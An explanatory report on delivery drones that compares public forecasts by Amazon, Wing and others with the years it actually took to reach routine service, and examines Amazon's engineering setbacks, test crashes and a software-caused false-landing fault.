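# Why demonstrated autonomy takes years to deploy: the record of delivery drones

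## What is a delivery drone, and what separates a demonstration from a deployment?

A delivery drone is an aircraft with no one on board that carries a small parcel to a customer, usually from a warehouse, shop or restaurant a few miles away. Most run on batteries and carry two to eight pounds. The parcel might be a takeaway meal, a phone charger, medicine or, in Rwanda and Ghana, blood for a hospital. Software flies the aircraft while a remote pilot, who is legally responsible for one or more drones in flight, watches on a screen that may be many miles from the drone.

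Drone delivery reached a wide public in December 2013, when Amazon showed a prototype on American television and expected to offer a service in about five years. Large-scale home delivery by drone in the United States began only around 2025 and 2026. That makes drones a useful case for estimating how long an autonomous machine takes to get from a working prototype to ordinary use.

A demonstration is a flight or short trial that shows the system can do the task at least once, under chosen conditions. A deployment is a service that ordinary customers can use routinely. A deployment is "at scale" when it has many sites and makes thousands of deliveries a day. A site is the warehouse, store or launch base from which a group of drones serves nearby homes. The deployment lag is the time from a public demonstration to a specified stage of deployment.

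Six companies come up repeatedly. Amazon Prime Air, the online retailer's own drone service, flies parcels from launch pads beside Amazon warehouses. Wing, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, has made more than a million deliveries for shops and restaurants. Zipline made its first delivery to a Rwandan hospital in 2016 and now also serves American homes. *Zipline nearly triples its value to $21.5bn as Walmart adds 300 sites* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company has agreed 300 more sites with Walmart. Matternet makes the M2 drone and the control software that the parcel company UPS uses in its drone business, according to Practical Ecommerce. Manna is an Irish company that flies takeaway food and groceries to suburban homes. Meituan, one of China's largest food-delivery platforms, flies meals by drone in Shenzhen and other cities.

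### One delivery, from order to return

Much of what outsiders know about these flights comes from environmental reviews that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, prepares when a company asks to fly in a new area. The rest comes from the companies' own descriptions.

Wing's *Meet the drones taking delivery to new heights* describes a delivery in which the customer orders at 1:00 p.m. and the drone reaches the yard at 1:16. Amazon says its deliveries typically take 45 to 90 minutes, and 30 at the fastest. Very little of Amazon's delivery time is spent flying, because the longest trip takes about six minutes at the top speed of its current drone, the MK30.

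Software makes the first decisions. Amazon uses a weather forecast to decide whether to offer the drone option. The customer then confirms a drop point in the front yard, back yard or driveway, and planning software assigns a drone, sets its route and keeps that route clear of the company's other flights. The FAA's *Environmental Assessment Dallas* (2025) describes how Zipline's software plans each route immediately before the flight, taking into account wind, weather risk and the number of people living below. People set the limits on these decisions. Zipline marks out zones around airports, military facilities and open-air crowds where its drones may not go, and Wing keeps a list of schools and day-care centres that its software can avoid at certain times of day.

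People still load delivery drones. By Amazon's account, employees at its former site in College Station, Texas, which flew the model before the MK30, took the item from a shelf, packed it in a cushioned box, carried it to the pad, brought a fresh battery, inspected the drone from propellers to frame, and put the battery and parcel inside. Wing has reduced this work with a Y-shaped stand, about ten feet tall, that can be placed in a shop's car park. According to the FAA's *Final Supplemental Environmental Assessment for Wing Aviation, LLC* (2025), the shop worker only has to put the parcel in a slot on the stand. The drone then lowers a hook and drifts sideways over the stand, whose two arms guide the hook into the slot. Scientific American's *Drone delivery has reached America's backyards* describes Zipline's version as a pylon with a drawer that checks the order's size and weight and a keypad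 for calling the drone.

The drone takes off straight up and then flies forward on its wings. Wing's aircraft cruise at 150 to 300 feet above the ground and Amazon's at roughly 180 to 377 feet. Nobody steers them. Amazon's flight monitors have no live video and follow each drone by lines and arrows on a map. Wing's pilots oversee several flights at once from a central room, watching weather and air traffic. If a Zipline drone strays outside its approved area, it should end the flight automatically, and the remote pilot can also order it to. Zipline's drones send one another their position, speed and intended path, so they can keep apart even when the pilot has lost contact with them.

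At the address, the software must check whether the drop point is safe. Amazon's MK30 hovers about 13 feet up and looks for people, pets, vehicles and other obstacles. If a person comes within about 16 feet of the drop point, it cancels the delivery, according to the FAA's *Finding of No Significant Impact/Record of Decision* (2026). If the area is clear, it drops the box through a pair of doors, so Amazon offers drone delivery only for items that can survive a 13-foot fall. Wing's drone hovers at 23 feet, can shift to avoid a parked car or a trampoline, and lowers the parcel on a line in about 30 seconds.

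Zipline's home-delivery drone stays much higher, at up to 300 feet, and lowers a small pod with its own propellers and cameras. The pod steers itself down and opens its floor, and the order drops about an inch. A Zipline engineer told Scientific American that the pod can tell concrete from a swimming pool. DroneXL's *Amazon Prime Air* (2026), a trade-press tracker, lists a parcel that an Amazon drone dropped into a customer's pool in Richmond, Texas, in August 2026, the second such case in a year.

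The flight home also follows a route set before take-off. Wing's drone lands on a charging pad and waits for its next job. At College Station, Amazon staff lifted the drone off the pad and inspected it before reloading it. Zipline's drone approaches a charging dock from underneath and rises until the fin on its back plugs in, so a gust pushes it into the dock rather than into the ground. It can use any free dock, not just the one it left.

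When a drone cannot complete a flight, software usually chooses how to end it, and people recover the aircraft afterwards. According to Wing's *Our commitment to a safer way to deliver*, its drones either turn back or land slowly, aiming for trees or fields where people are less likely to be, and Wing sends staff to collect the aircraft. Zipline's drones can descend by parachute.

### Aircraft that hover and aircraft that do not

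All three home-delivery drones use propellers to rise vertically and hover over the yard. They fly the rest of the way on wings, which takes much less power than hovering. Zipline's older long-range drone, Platform 1 (P1), is a fixed-wing aircraft and cannot hover. A slingshot launches it, it drops its parcel by parachute as it passes, and a line catches a hook on its tail when it returns.

The figures for Amazon and Wing in the table below come from the FAA's reviews, and those for Zipline come from the company itself. "Reach" is how far from its base the drone can deliver and still fly back.

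| Aircraft | Payload | Reach | Cruise speed | How the parcel comes down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon MK30 | 5 lb | 7.5 miles | up to 73 mph | dropped from about 13 feet |
| Wing Hummingbird 7000W-B | 2.7 lb | 6 miles | 59 mph | on a line from 23 feet |
| Wing Hummingbird 8000-A | 5 lb | 6 miles | 59 mph | on a line from 23 feet |
| Zipline Platform 2 (P2) | 8 lb | 10 miles | 70 mph | in a pod on a line from up to 300 feet |
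| Zipline Platform 1 (P1) | 4 lb | about 60 miles | 60 mph | by parachute from 60 to 80 feet |

Wing lists its drone's cruise speed as 60 or 65 mph, slightly above the FAA's figure. The drones' weights differ far more than their speeds. The MK30 weighs about 78 pounds empty, which DroneXL calculates as 15.6 pounds of aircraft per pound of cargo, compared with 6.9 for Zipline's P2 and about 5 for the smaller Wing drone.

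Hovering makes deliveries more precise. The P1 needs a drop zone about the size of two parking spaces, which a rural clinic can easily provide but a suburban garden often cannot. Zipline designed the P2, which hovers, to hit a target about the size of a lounge chair. Hovering also shortens a drone's range, so a service needs more sites to cover the same area. A circle with a 60-mile radius covers about 11,300 square miles, roughly the size of the 10,904-square-mile area around Dallas and Fort Worth where Zipline applied to fly the P2. Zipline asked for up to 75 sites and 500 docks to serve that area, which the FAA cleared in its *Finding of No Significant Impact and Record of Decision* (December 2025).

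A home-delivery company has to build many sites, each serving a small area, and a film of one drone over one lawn doesn't show the equipment each site needs. A Wing site takes up part of a car park, with a fence, a storage container and up to 24 launch pads. Each of Amazon's planned Florida sites is next to an existing warehouse and needs a control station, a maintenance area, battery storage, paved pads and a fence.

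### Five milestones for measuring the lag

As Zipline shows, the aircraft itself may change little between demonstration and deployment. Scientific American's reporter watched a drone lower its pod into a mock backyard on a cattle ranch south of San Francisco, when the same basic system was already making thousands of deliveries a day in Texas and Arkansas. Zipline chose the lawn on the ranch, and its chief technology officer was there to explain the loading, but in service restaurant staff load the pods and the drones deliver to customers' lawns. Zipline also can't control demand. On one heavy day, a fifth of the homes in one area placed an order. The company had expected 30 to 40 drones to be enough for a ten-mile circle and found that it needed many more.

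Zipline's plan for Dallas, which it gave to the FAA, started with five sites making 20 flights a day each, within 2.5 miles. By month 18 there would be 75 sites, with an expected average of 100 flights a day each, within ten miles and around the clock. Total daily flights would rise from 100 to 7,500, all with the same drone, the P2. The project's deployment date would differ by about a year and a half depending on whether the first month or month 18 counted as deployment.

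Five milestones make the dating explicit.

1. Public demonstration: the company first shows the aircraft carrying a parcel, on film or in front of an audience.
2. First delivery to a real customer: someone outside the company orders an item and receives it by drone. One house is enough.
3. Licence to carry goods for pay: in the United States this is the Part 135 certificate, an air carrier licence. As the FAA's *Package Delivery by Drone (Part 135)* explains, a company also needs an exemption or waiver to deliver beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), meaning flight where no pilot can see the drone with the naked eye.
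4. Routine service without visual observers: ordinary customers in the area can order on a normal day, and the company no longer posts people on the ground to watch the sky and warn the pilot of other aircraft.
5. Thousands of deliveries a day, across all of a company's sites.

The first three milestones are events, so they have firm dates, but a company reaches the last two gradually, and the evidence is often its own announcement. A forecast that the technology will work comes true at the second milestone, while a forecast that people will be able to buy the service comes true only at the fourth.

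Amazon has passed all five, and its lag from the December 2013 television appearance is three years or more than twelve, depending on which one counts as deployment. The first customer delivery came on 7 December 2016 near Cambridge, England, 13 minutes after the order (Reisinger, 2016, *Watch Amazon’s Prime Air Complete Its First Drone Delivery*). That beat Amazon's own five-year estimate, though GeekWire noted that the trial had only two customers. The Part 135 certificate followed at the end of August 2020, after six years and nine months. It gave Amazon only permission, and the headline of *Amazon Prime Air Becomes Third Drone Delivery Company in the U.S* (Dukowitz, 2020) added that Amazon had shared no launch plans. The fourth date is the least certain. The best candidate is November 2024, almost eleven years on, when Amazon began service near Phoenix and in College Station with the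 MK30, the aircraft it now has FAA permission to fly beyond visual line of sight. But Amazon stopped flying for more than two months in early 2025 over a possible safety problem, according to Flying's *Amazon Drone Delivery is Back in Action*, so a strict reader could put "routine" in the spring of that year. The fifth date relies on Amazon's own claim. In August 2026, twelve years and eight months after the demonstration, *Amazon Prime Air drone delivery is expanding to nearly 500 US cities* (Greenawalt, 2026), on Amazon's news site, cited "thousands of deliveries made daily" but did not give the day on which Amazon first reached that level.

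## What was promised between 2013 and 2022, and when did it happen?

Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, gave the best-known forecast in the 2013 broadcast. Over the next nine years, other people at Amazon, Google and the FAA gave their own dates. Sceptics seldom did. The only sceptical forecast specific enough to check comes from *'Overpromised and underdelivered'* (Soper and Day, 2022), a Bloomberg investigation of Amazon's drone programme.

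Each error in the table is the time from the last date the forecast allowed to the event that best matches the forecast's wording. Where two events could match, the table gives both.

| Date | Who | Forecast | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2013 | Jeff Bezos, Amazon | Home delivery possible in four or five years, not before 2015 | First US customers in December 2022; service beyond visual line of sight in November 2024 | 4 or 6 years late |
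| August 2014 | Nick Roy, Google's Project Wing | "Years from a product" | First commercial service in April 2019 | Correct, but he gave no date |
| June 2015 | Michael Whitaker, FAA | Rule for commercial drones within a year | Rule issued in 2016, for line-of-sight flight | About on time |
| November 2015 | David Vos, Project Wing | Commercial business running in 2017 | Australia in April 2019; United States in October 2019 | 1.3 or 1.8 years late |
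| December 2016 | Amazon | English trial to grow from two customers to dozens within months, then hundreds | First public service in Britain in February 2026 | About 9 years late, if public service is the test |
| June 2019 | Jeff Wilke, Amazon | New drone delivering "in months" (internal goal: end of 2019) | First US customers in December 2022 | 3 years late |
| April 2022 | Soper and Day | FAA approval of commercial drone deliveries "years" away | FAA cleared two Amazon sites in November and December 2022 | More than a year too pessimistic |
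| Mid-2022 | Amazon | Deliveries in Lockeford and College Station by the end of the year | Both began in late December 2022 | None |
| Late 2022 | Amazon | MK30 drone in service in 2024 | In service in November 2024 | None |

### Bezos and the FAA's rules

Bezos hedged more than most later accounts suggest. In the transcript, CBS News' *Amazon's Jeff Bezos looks to the future* (2013), he said he didn't want anyone to think the service was "just around the corner" and that it needed "years of additional work from this point". Charlie Rose asked whether that meant five years or ten. Bezos, calling himself an optimist, ruled out any date before 2015 because the FAA's rules could not arrive sooner, and said even that was "probably a little optimistic". He added: "But could it be, you know, four, five years? I think so."

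Taken literally, this says only that four or five years was possible. Newspapers reported it as much more certain. The Washington Times (2013) said the next day that drones would be doing much of Amazon's delivery within five years, which is still far from true. According to Herrera (2026), in *Amazon isn't giving up on Jeff Bezos' drone deliveries dream*, Amazon's drones had delivered hundreds of thousands of packages by August 2026, while the company delivers nearly 20 million packages a day in the United States by all methods. Popular Science's *Warning* instead used the early end of the range, quoting Bezos as saying "as early as 2015", and said the publicity deserved scorn.

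How far the FAA condition excuses Bezos depends on which rule he meant. He described drones that fly themselves to homes up to ten miles from a warehouse. If he meant a general rule for such flights, the United States still had none in August 2026, so the condition for his forecast had not been met. But Amazon started its service anyway, using permissions that the FAA granted to the company individually, so the rule was not the strict precondition that Bezos took it to be.

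Waiting for individual permissions doesn't explain the whole delay either. Amazon got its air carrier certificate in August 2020 but did not deliver to a US customer until 28 months later. In late 2021 it asked the FAA to lift some of the restrictions on the MK27-2, the model before the MK30. The FAA refused a year later because Amazon had not supplied enough data to show that the drone could fly safely over people, roads or buildings, according to Newsio's *Amazon's 100 drone deliveries puts Prime Air far behind Alphabet's Wing* (2023), a repost of a CNBC report.

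Amazon went further than Bezos in a 2013 public relations question-and-answer page, quoted by iClarified, which promised that the technology would be ready as soon as the rules were, perhaps in 2015. Amazon's head of public policy, Paul Misener, repeated the promise to Congress in June 2015. Fortune's *Here's when Amazon could start drone deliveries* (2015) reports that at the same hearing Whitaker, the FAA's deputy administrator, said "The rule will be in place within a year."

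Whitaker was about right, as the FAA issued the rule, known as Part 107, in 2016. But it made little difference to Amazon because it required the pilot to keep the drone in sight unless the agency granted a waiver. This was foreseeable, since the draft had contained the same limit since February 2015. That month, Fortune (2015) reported that Amazon no longer gave a date on its web page and said only that the service would "take some time".

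In 2013, Bezos said the main engineering problem was "putting in all the redundancy, all the reliability" needed to keep a drone from landing on someone's head. The FAA had published a road map a few weeks earlier, and Digital Trends pointed out at the time that it called for minimum standards for "sense and avoid" systems, now usually called detect-and-avoid, before anything like Prime Air could operate. Former and current employees told Soper and Day that the 2013 prototypes could barely fly a mile and that gusts tossed them about, which viewers who heard "10-mile radius" had no way of knowing.

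### Project Wing's missed year

Google announced Project Wing in August 2014, after about 30 test flights in Queensland, Australia. In one, a drone took off half a mile from a cattle ranch and lowered a package of dog treats to a man in a field. Nextgov's *Inside Google's Secret Drone-Delivery Program* (2014) reports that Roy, the roboticist who led the project's first two years, was asked to find out whether the idea was worth pursuing. He concluded that it was, but said the team had not yet built a reliable system that people could order from. The Independent's *Google unveils secret delivery drone program dubbed 'Project Wing'* quotes him telling reporters, "It's years from a product."

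His successor, Vos, told an air traffic control convention near Washington that Project Wing aimed to have a "commercial business up and running in 2017" (Morgan, 2015, *Google aims to begin drone package deliveries in 2017*, Reuters). Google's research lab then told trade reporters that it hoped to meet that date but was not promising to, according to Post & Parcel's *Google X hopes to start drone deliveries in 2017*.

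Vos had reason to be cautious. Google had abandoned the aircraft shown in the Queensland film because it was too hard to control, and had registered two replacement models with the FAA the month before his speech, as Business Insider's *Google says it wants to deliver packages with drones by 2017* noted. The FAA had not yet finished Part 107 or a rule for longer flights. He was allowing about two years to prove a new aircraft and get permission to use it.

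It took about three and a half years. Wing (2019) announced its first commercial service, in the suburbs of Canberra, on 8 April 2019, after 18 months of trials and more than 3,000 deliveries to Australian homes. The service was small, with 100 homes eligible at first, according to Carey's *Wing Launches Drone Delivery Service In Australia*. Wing's US service began that October in Christiansburg, Virginia, with the pharmacy chain Walgreens and the parcel company FedEx among its partners. Since Vos was speaking in Washington about talks with the FAA, the American date is arguably the fairer test of his promise.

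### Amazon's later dates

When Amazon announced its two-customer trial near Cambridge, it said that "in the coming months" it would invite dozens of people living within several miles, and then hundreds more. The trial never became a public service. UAS Vision's *Amazon's Drone Delivery Dream Evaporates*, a repost of a 2021 Wired report, reports that well over 100 Prime Air employees lost their jobs as Amazon closed part of its British operation. Amazon's first public deliveries outside the United States began in February 2026 in Darlington, in northern England, according to the trade publication PPC Land.

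Wilke, who ran Amazon's consumer business, made the company's least accurate short-range forecast. He unveiled a new drone design in Las Vegas in June 2019 and said, according to GeekWire, "You're going to see this new drone delivering packages to customers in months." SiliconANGLE's *Amazon's new hexagonal delivery drones will take flight within 'months'* (2019) noted that he gave no location or number of customers, and that Amazon was still working out arrangements with government agencies. The company didn't yet have its air carrier certificate.

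Soper and Day report that Wilke had planned to be more specific and promise deliveries by the end of 2019, and that he told the drone team so at a meeting. Employees knew that the date was unrealistic but didn't dare to say so. If that account is right, Amazon already had the information it needed for a better forecast, but nobody told Wilke.

Three years later, Amazon met its deadline. In June 2022 it said that customers in Lockeford, a Californian town of about 4,000 people, would receive drone deliveries "later this year", but that it still needed permission from the FAA and local officials. It soon added College Station, Texas, with the same deadline. The clearance for California came in November and the one for Texas in early December, according to DroneDJ (2022). FreightWaves' *Amazon drone delivery officially live in California, Texas* reports that David Carbon, the head of Prime Air,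 announced the first deliveries from both sites on Christmas Eve.

Wilke's forecast and the Lockeford forecast both covered only the months ahead, but only the second came true, so the time span can't explain the difference. By 2022 Amazon had a certificate and a later version of the same drone, and it had named a town. It was also promising far less, since a single delivery would fulfill the forecast.

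The forecast that the MK30 would enter service in 2024 also came true, about a month before the year ended. Carbon's other 2022 forecast, 500 million packages a year by 2030, is not yet due.

### The sceptics

Soper and Day wrote in April 2022 that it would be "years before" the FAA approved commercial drone deliveries. Read literally, this was already wrong. The FAA had given Wing the first air carrier certificate for a drone company on 23 April 2019, which FAA (2019) said "paved the way" for commercial package delivery in Virginia, and Wing had been delivering to homes there since that October. Amazon received its clearances within eight months of the prediction.

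The reporters may have meant approval for routine flights without people watching the sky. If so, they were right, since Amazon began such service in November 2024, two years and seven months after the article. They also had good reason for doubt. Amazon had missed its goal of 2,500 test flights in 2021, set a goal of 12,000 for 2022, and completed fewer than 200 by late February.

Other doubts from the period are too vague to check against what happened. IEEE Spectrum said in April 2019 that it was "not totally convinced" Wing's uses would prove sustainable in the long term. After the British redundancies in 2021, Tech.co's *Amazon's Prime Air Drone Delivery Project Isn't Taking Off* concluded that the dream of drone-packed skies "appears to be dead", but nobody had said how many drones would make a sky "packed". The mood has since changed, and Axios' *Drone delivery's next challenge* (2026)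 described drone delivery in August 2026 as about to become mainstream across the United States.

Insiders told Wired that Amazon's British project "was never going to get off the ground", a remark repeated in iPhone in Canada's *Amazon's Drone Delivery Team Reportedly 'Collapsing Inwards'*. They were talking only about that operation, which Amazon wound down. The Darlington service came more than four years later, with a different aircraft, so it doesn't prove them wrong.

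The pessimists mostly avoided claims that could turn out false. Only one made forecasts that can be checked, which is too little evidence to conclude that they predicted better than the companies.

### Three companies, five milestones

The table below applies the five milestones to Amazon, Wing and Zipline. Figures in brackets are years since the company's public demonstration.

| Milestone | Amazon | Wing | Zipline |
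|---|---|---|---|
| Public demonstration | December 2013 | August 2014 | 2016 or earlier |
| First delivery to a real customer | December 2016, England (3) | 2016, Virginia (2) | 2016, Rwanda |
| US licence to carry goods for pay | August 2020 (6.8) | April 2019 (4.6) | 2022 (about 6) |
| Routine service without visual observers | November 2024, United States (10.9) | April 2019 at the earliest, Australia (4.6) | Before 2022, Rwanda; about 2023, United States (about 7) |
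| Thousands of deliveries a day | By August 2026 (12.7) | Just over 1,000 a day in 2022 (about 8) | By 2026 (about 10) |

Several of these dates are judgement calls. Wing's first real customers were staff and students at Virginia Tech, who received hundreds of orders from the restaurant chain Chipotle in 2016, but Wing calls that event a demonstration. The Canberra date is right only if Wing had no observers on the ground. Zipline's chief executive told CNBC that its drones had flown 40 million commercial miles autonomously before the company sought US certification, which suggests routine service in Africa well before 2022. Its customers there were mainly hospitals and clinics rather than households. Zipline's American date is based on CNBC's report in May 2023 that the FAA had recently certified the company's detect-and-avoid system, which let it fly beyond visual line of sight.

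The dates of the first deliveries were a poor guide to which company would reach the fourth milestone first. All three companies had reached the second milestone, delivering something to an outsider, by the end of 2016. Wing then needed less than three years to open a public service, and Amazon needed almost eight to offer one without observers.

The companies also reached the milestones in different orders. Zipline ran a working service abroad for years before it had a US licence, and Wing opened in Canberra 15 days before it received its own. Amazon got its licence before it had a public service anywhere. Its lag looks even longer next to that of newer aircraft. Zipline unveiled the P2 in March 2023 and was making thousands of deliveries a day with it by 2026, roughly three years later. Amazon's MK30 took about two years from announcement to service. Both companies already had a certificate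 and staff who had been through the process, so they had done some of the slow work with their first aircraft.

### Aircraft, approval or demand?

Bezos, Vos and Wilke each had a particular aircraft when they made their forecasts, and none of those aircraft entered public service as first shown. Amazon worked through more than two dozen concepts before its 2019 design, and made its first US customer deliveries with the second version of that design. Some of the delay therefore came from engineering, and all three made the mistake of forecasting a date while the design was still changing.

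Errors about approval are harder to isolate, because the FAA's decisions depended partly on what the aircraft could be shown to do. In Herrera's account, both the FAA and Amazon were at fault. The FAA's usual methods for evaluating aircraft assume a human pilot on board, so Amazon had to build its standards from scratch. Former employees also told Herrera that Amazon had treated the project as a technology problem and hired too few people who knew the regulatory system. Reese Mozer, a drone executive who remembered the 2013 broadcast, told CNBC that people in the industry "could foresee many of the challenges" at the time.

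Forecasters said little about demand, but it was the first visible problem once service began. By May 2023 Amazon had made 100 deliveries from Lockeford and College Station combined, against an internal projection of 10,000 for the year. Employees told CNBC that the Lockeford drones served two homes, next door to each other and less than a mile from the warehouse. Amazon said thousands of people had expressed interest, but customers said the company was offering them gift cards to order.

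That could mean that people didn't want the service, or that Amazon wasn't allowed to offer it to enough of them. FreightWaves' *Amazon says Prime Air has completed just 100 drone deliveries* favours the second explanation, since Amazon's permissions ruled out flying at night, over people or beyond an observer's sight. Wing's record in Australia also supports it. In 2022 Wing was making about 1,000 deliveries a day there in an area with 70,000 to 100,000 residents, or roughly one a day for every 70 to 100 people. Amazon met its 2022 deadline in Lockeford and College Station, where some residents complained about the noise, but it has since left both.

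## What went wrong in the air between Amazon's prototype and its service?

Part of Amazon's long delay came from the aircraft. The short-range drone that Bezos showed in 2013 was an octocopter, which flies on eight propellers and has no wing. Amazon wanted a drone with an aeroplane's range that could also change direction like a helicopter, avoid trees and power lines, hover over a garden in bad weather and find the address without human help. A short octocopter flight could demonstrate very little of this.

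Gur Kimchi, a software engineer, ran the project from 2013. He had his team design the whole machine and build the prototypes by hand instead of contracting out parts of the work. Employees told Soper and Day that this gave Amazon control of the design but slowed the work. Staff wound the copper wire for the motors themselves, which a supplier could have done faster. The team also had to write software that could recognise obstacles through cameras and tell a swimming pool from a driveway. The work lasted until June 2019, when Amazon unveiled a six-propeller aircraft. That was five and a half years after the broadcast and three and a half years before the first US customer.

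### Eighty-five pounds to carry five

The aircraft weighed about 85 pounds and could carry packages of up to five pounds. Amazon chose that payload because about 85% of the packages it delivers weigh five pounds or less. It also wanted as much range as possible to reach more customers. Raising the delivery radius from six miles to seven enlarges the area served by 36%.

Payload and range both add weight, and added weight leads to more. A heavier parcel needs larger motors and a larger battery. The drone must lift those too, along with a stronger frame to hold them, and that takes still more battery. Suppose that the frame, motors and electronics make up a fixed share *s* of the take-off weight *W*, and the battery a fixed share *b*. For a parcel of weight *P*, the take-off weight is then

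*W* = *P* / (1 − *s* − *b*)

The model that made Amazon's first US deliveries, the MK27-2, took off at about 92 pounds with a five-pound parcel, according to the FAA's *Amazon Prime Air Amendment to Operations Specifications (OpSpecs)* (2025). The aircraft therefore made up about 95% of the total, and at that ratio each extra pound of parcel would add about 18 pounds to the take-off weight. If Amazon had cut the aircraft's share to 90%, the MK27-2 would have weighed 50 pounds at take-off with the same parcel. The current model, the MK30, takes off at 83.2 pounds with the same payload, a fairly modest improvement.

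Antoine Deux, a senior engineer who left the programme in 2018, called this "a vicious circle" and thought Amazon's drone was too heavy. Google's weighed about 11 pounds. Weight also makes faults more dangerous, because an 83-pound drone hits the ground with at least seven times the energy of an 11-pound one falling from the same height. Wing settled for smaller parcels and opened a public service more than three years before Amazon did. That fits Deux's view but doesn't prove it, since Wing also started under a different regulator, in Australia.

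The change from hovering to winged flight was also difficult. The propellers carry all the weight in a hover, while in forward flight the wing carries it and the propellers only push. During the change, the drone is too slow for the wing to hold it up, so the propellers have to lift and push at the same time. If the wing meets the air at too steep an angle, it stalls and loses much of its lift, often when the drone has little height in which to recover.

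The US military's V-22 Osprey had trouble with the same change from hover to cruise, and smaller makers still do. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) keeps short records of drone accidents, based largely on what operators tell it. In AAIB (2025), a test drone from ARC Aerosystems pitched up, rolled and flew into the ground during the change, 23 seconds after take-off. In AAIB (2026), a Tekever drone stalled at the same stage of flight.

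### The crashes of 2021

By 2021 Amazon was testing the MK27 series at Pendleton, a drone test range at a regional airport in eastern Oregon. Soper and Day counted five crashes there in four months. Oregon Public Broadcasting (OPB) reported in *Amazon drone deliveries nearly ready for prime time* (2022) that FAA documents it had obtained show a crash almost every month from May 2021 to February 2022. Amazon told OPB that those crashes involved a retired model, not the version it was about to use in California.

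In the May crash, a propeller came off, and the drone tumbled and landed upside down with its other motors still running. Amazon's staff cleared the wreckage before notifying federal officials, so no inspection took place. The FAA advised the company not to disturb crash sites.

The June crash was worse. A motor stopped while the drone was changing from a vertical climb to forward flight. A function that should then have landed the drone automatically didn't work. The drone flipped over, and a function meant to stabilise it failed as well. It fell about 160 feet, and the battery caught fire. Soper and Day put the burned area at 25 acres, while the FAA report quoted by DroneDJ mentions only "several acres" of wheat stubble. Federal regulators then questioned whether the drone was airworthy.

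The timing may explain why both safety functions failed. A hovering drone that loses one of its six motors still gets upward thrust from the other five, and a drone in fast forward flight can glide for a while. During the switch between hovering and forward flight, it has neither the full upward thrust of a hover nor the full lift of a wing, so a safety function that works in steady flight may not work then. The 2013 octocopter had no wing and never had to make this switch.

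Amazon's spokesman, Av Zammit, said the company expected such events in rigorous testing, learned from each flight and had never injured anyone. That is a reasonable defence of crashes in general, since engineers test aircraft to find their limits. But Amazon hoped to use these drones in public trials, and FAA officials said its representatives had delayed inquiries into the crashes, according to a Business Insider report summarised in DroneDJ's *Amazon reportedly stalled FAA inquiries into delivery drone crashes*.

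### A new boss and a faster pace

In 2020 Amazon moved Prime Air into its operations division and replaced the programme's head, Kimchi, with David Carbon, who had run a Boeing factory in South Carolina. The New York Times had reported that the factory tended to put production ahead of safety, both before and during Carbon's time there. Boeing executives defended the plant's commitment to safety.

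Employees credited Carbon with bringing discipline to Prime Air, and he contracted out some of the production that Kimchi had kept in-house. But more than 200 people left in 2021, over twice as many as the year before. Former employees told Herrera that losing many of the original staff stalled the project while Carbon rebuilt its technical teams.

The team was also far behind on testing. Its 2022 goal required an average of about 230 test flights a week, but in the first eight weeks of the year it flew fewer than 25 a week.

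Several employees said that managers were taking risks to catch up. David Johnson, a flight assistant in Oregon, told Soper and Day that Amazon often ran tests without a full crew, so the person inspecting the drone might have to switch quickly to watching the sky. He said a drone once took off while he was still working through his checklist. Two other former employees also said that people did several jobs. Zammit called the claims false and said that each crew member had one role per flight, with no time limits.

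In California, some crew members objected to a test because a farmer was driving a tractor in the flight path. They said a team leader went ahead on the grounds that the drone would not pass directly over the farmer. Amazon says the tractor entered the field after launch and the crew landed the drone quickly.

Cheddi Skeete, a project manager, objected to resuming tests five days after a motor failure. Colleagues told him they had checked about 180 motors on some 30 drones, but he doubted they had had time. Amazon disputed the number of motors that needed checking. It fired Skeete in March 2022 and denied his claim that it did so because he had raised concerns.

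Outsiders can't settle these disputes from the published accounts. The complaint that matters most for the engineering is about access to crash videos. Under Kimchi, employees could watch them to work out what had gone wrong, but current and former staff said that Carbon let only selected people see them, so fewer engineers could learn from each crash. Some thought the reason was fear of leaks.

### The MK30 and the false landing

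The MK30 had its own accidents before and soon after it entered service in November 2024. According to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*, two MK30s collided at Pendleton that September during tests of how the drone flies with a failed engine.

The more revealing accident came on 16 December 2024. According to DroneXL (2025), an MK30 dropped a package at a dummy house, climbed to 217 feet and cut the power to all six propellers. Four minutes later another MK30 did the same at 183 feet, above a taxiway. Both drones had wrongly registered that they were on the ground, so their software shut down the motors as it does after a landing. A motor failure usually affects one aircraft, but a software fault exists in every aircraft that runs the same version, so it is not surprising that two drones crashed within four minutes.

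Bloomberg reported that a software update had made the drone's lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser light, more sensitive, and that light rain then produced false readings. DroneXL and DroneDJ (2025) repeated this account. However, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US aviation accidents, found no rain in the area that day, according to FLYING's coverage of the final report. The probable cause, in the copy at RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, is "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update", with no mention of weather. The software update is therefore well established as a cause, but the rain is not. If it was dry, Amazon can't blame the crashes on unusual weather, because the only new thing was its own update.

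Amazon had also removed a safeguard that might have prevented the Oregon crashes. Earlier models had "squat switches", metal prongs that physically confirmed a landing, according to Unmanned Airspace's *Amazon responds to media as NTSB releases findings from Oregon drone crashes*. The MK27's software originally registered a landing only when two of three sensors agreed. UAS Vision's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Prior to Drone Crashes* suggests that Amazon may have dropped this check on the MK30 to save money, or because the MK30 drops parcels from the air, whereas the MK27 was designed to land in customers' yards. The second reason is weak, because the MK30 still lands at its base after every flight and its software still has to detect the ground.

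The FAA approved Amazon's changes, including adjustments to the altitude sensing, on 12 March 2025. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025) reports that a company spokesperson declined to explain how the new system works but told Bloomberg that it used several sensor inputs, so that one false lidar reading could no longer cause an accident. In effect, Amazon returned to the older model's principle that no single sensor should be able to stop the motors.

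The same system had a second, unexpected weakness, which Amazon found only after it began serving customers near Phoenix. Desert dust could interfere with the sensors and, in what the company called "extremely rare cases", give a wrong altitude. Amazon paused its service from January to April 2025 because of this problem.

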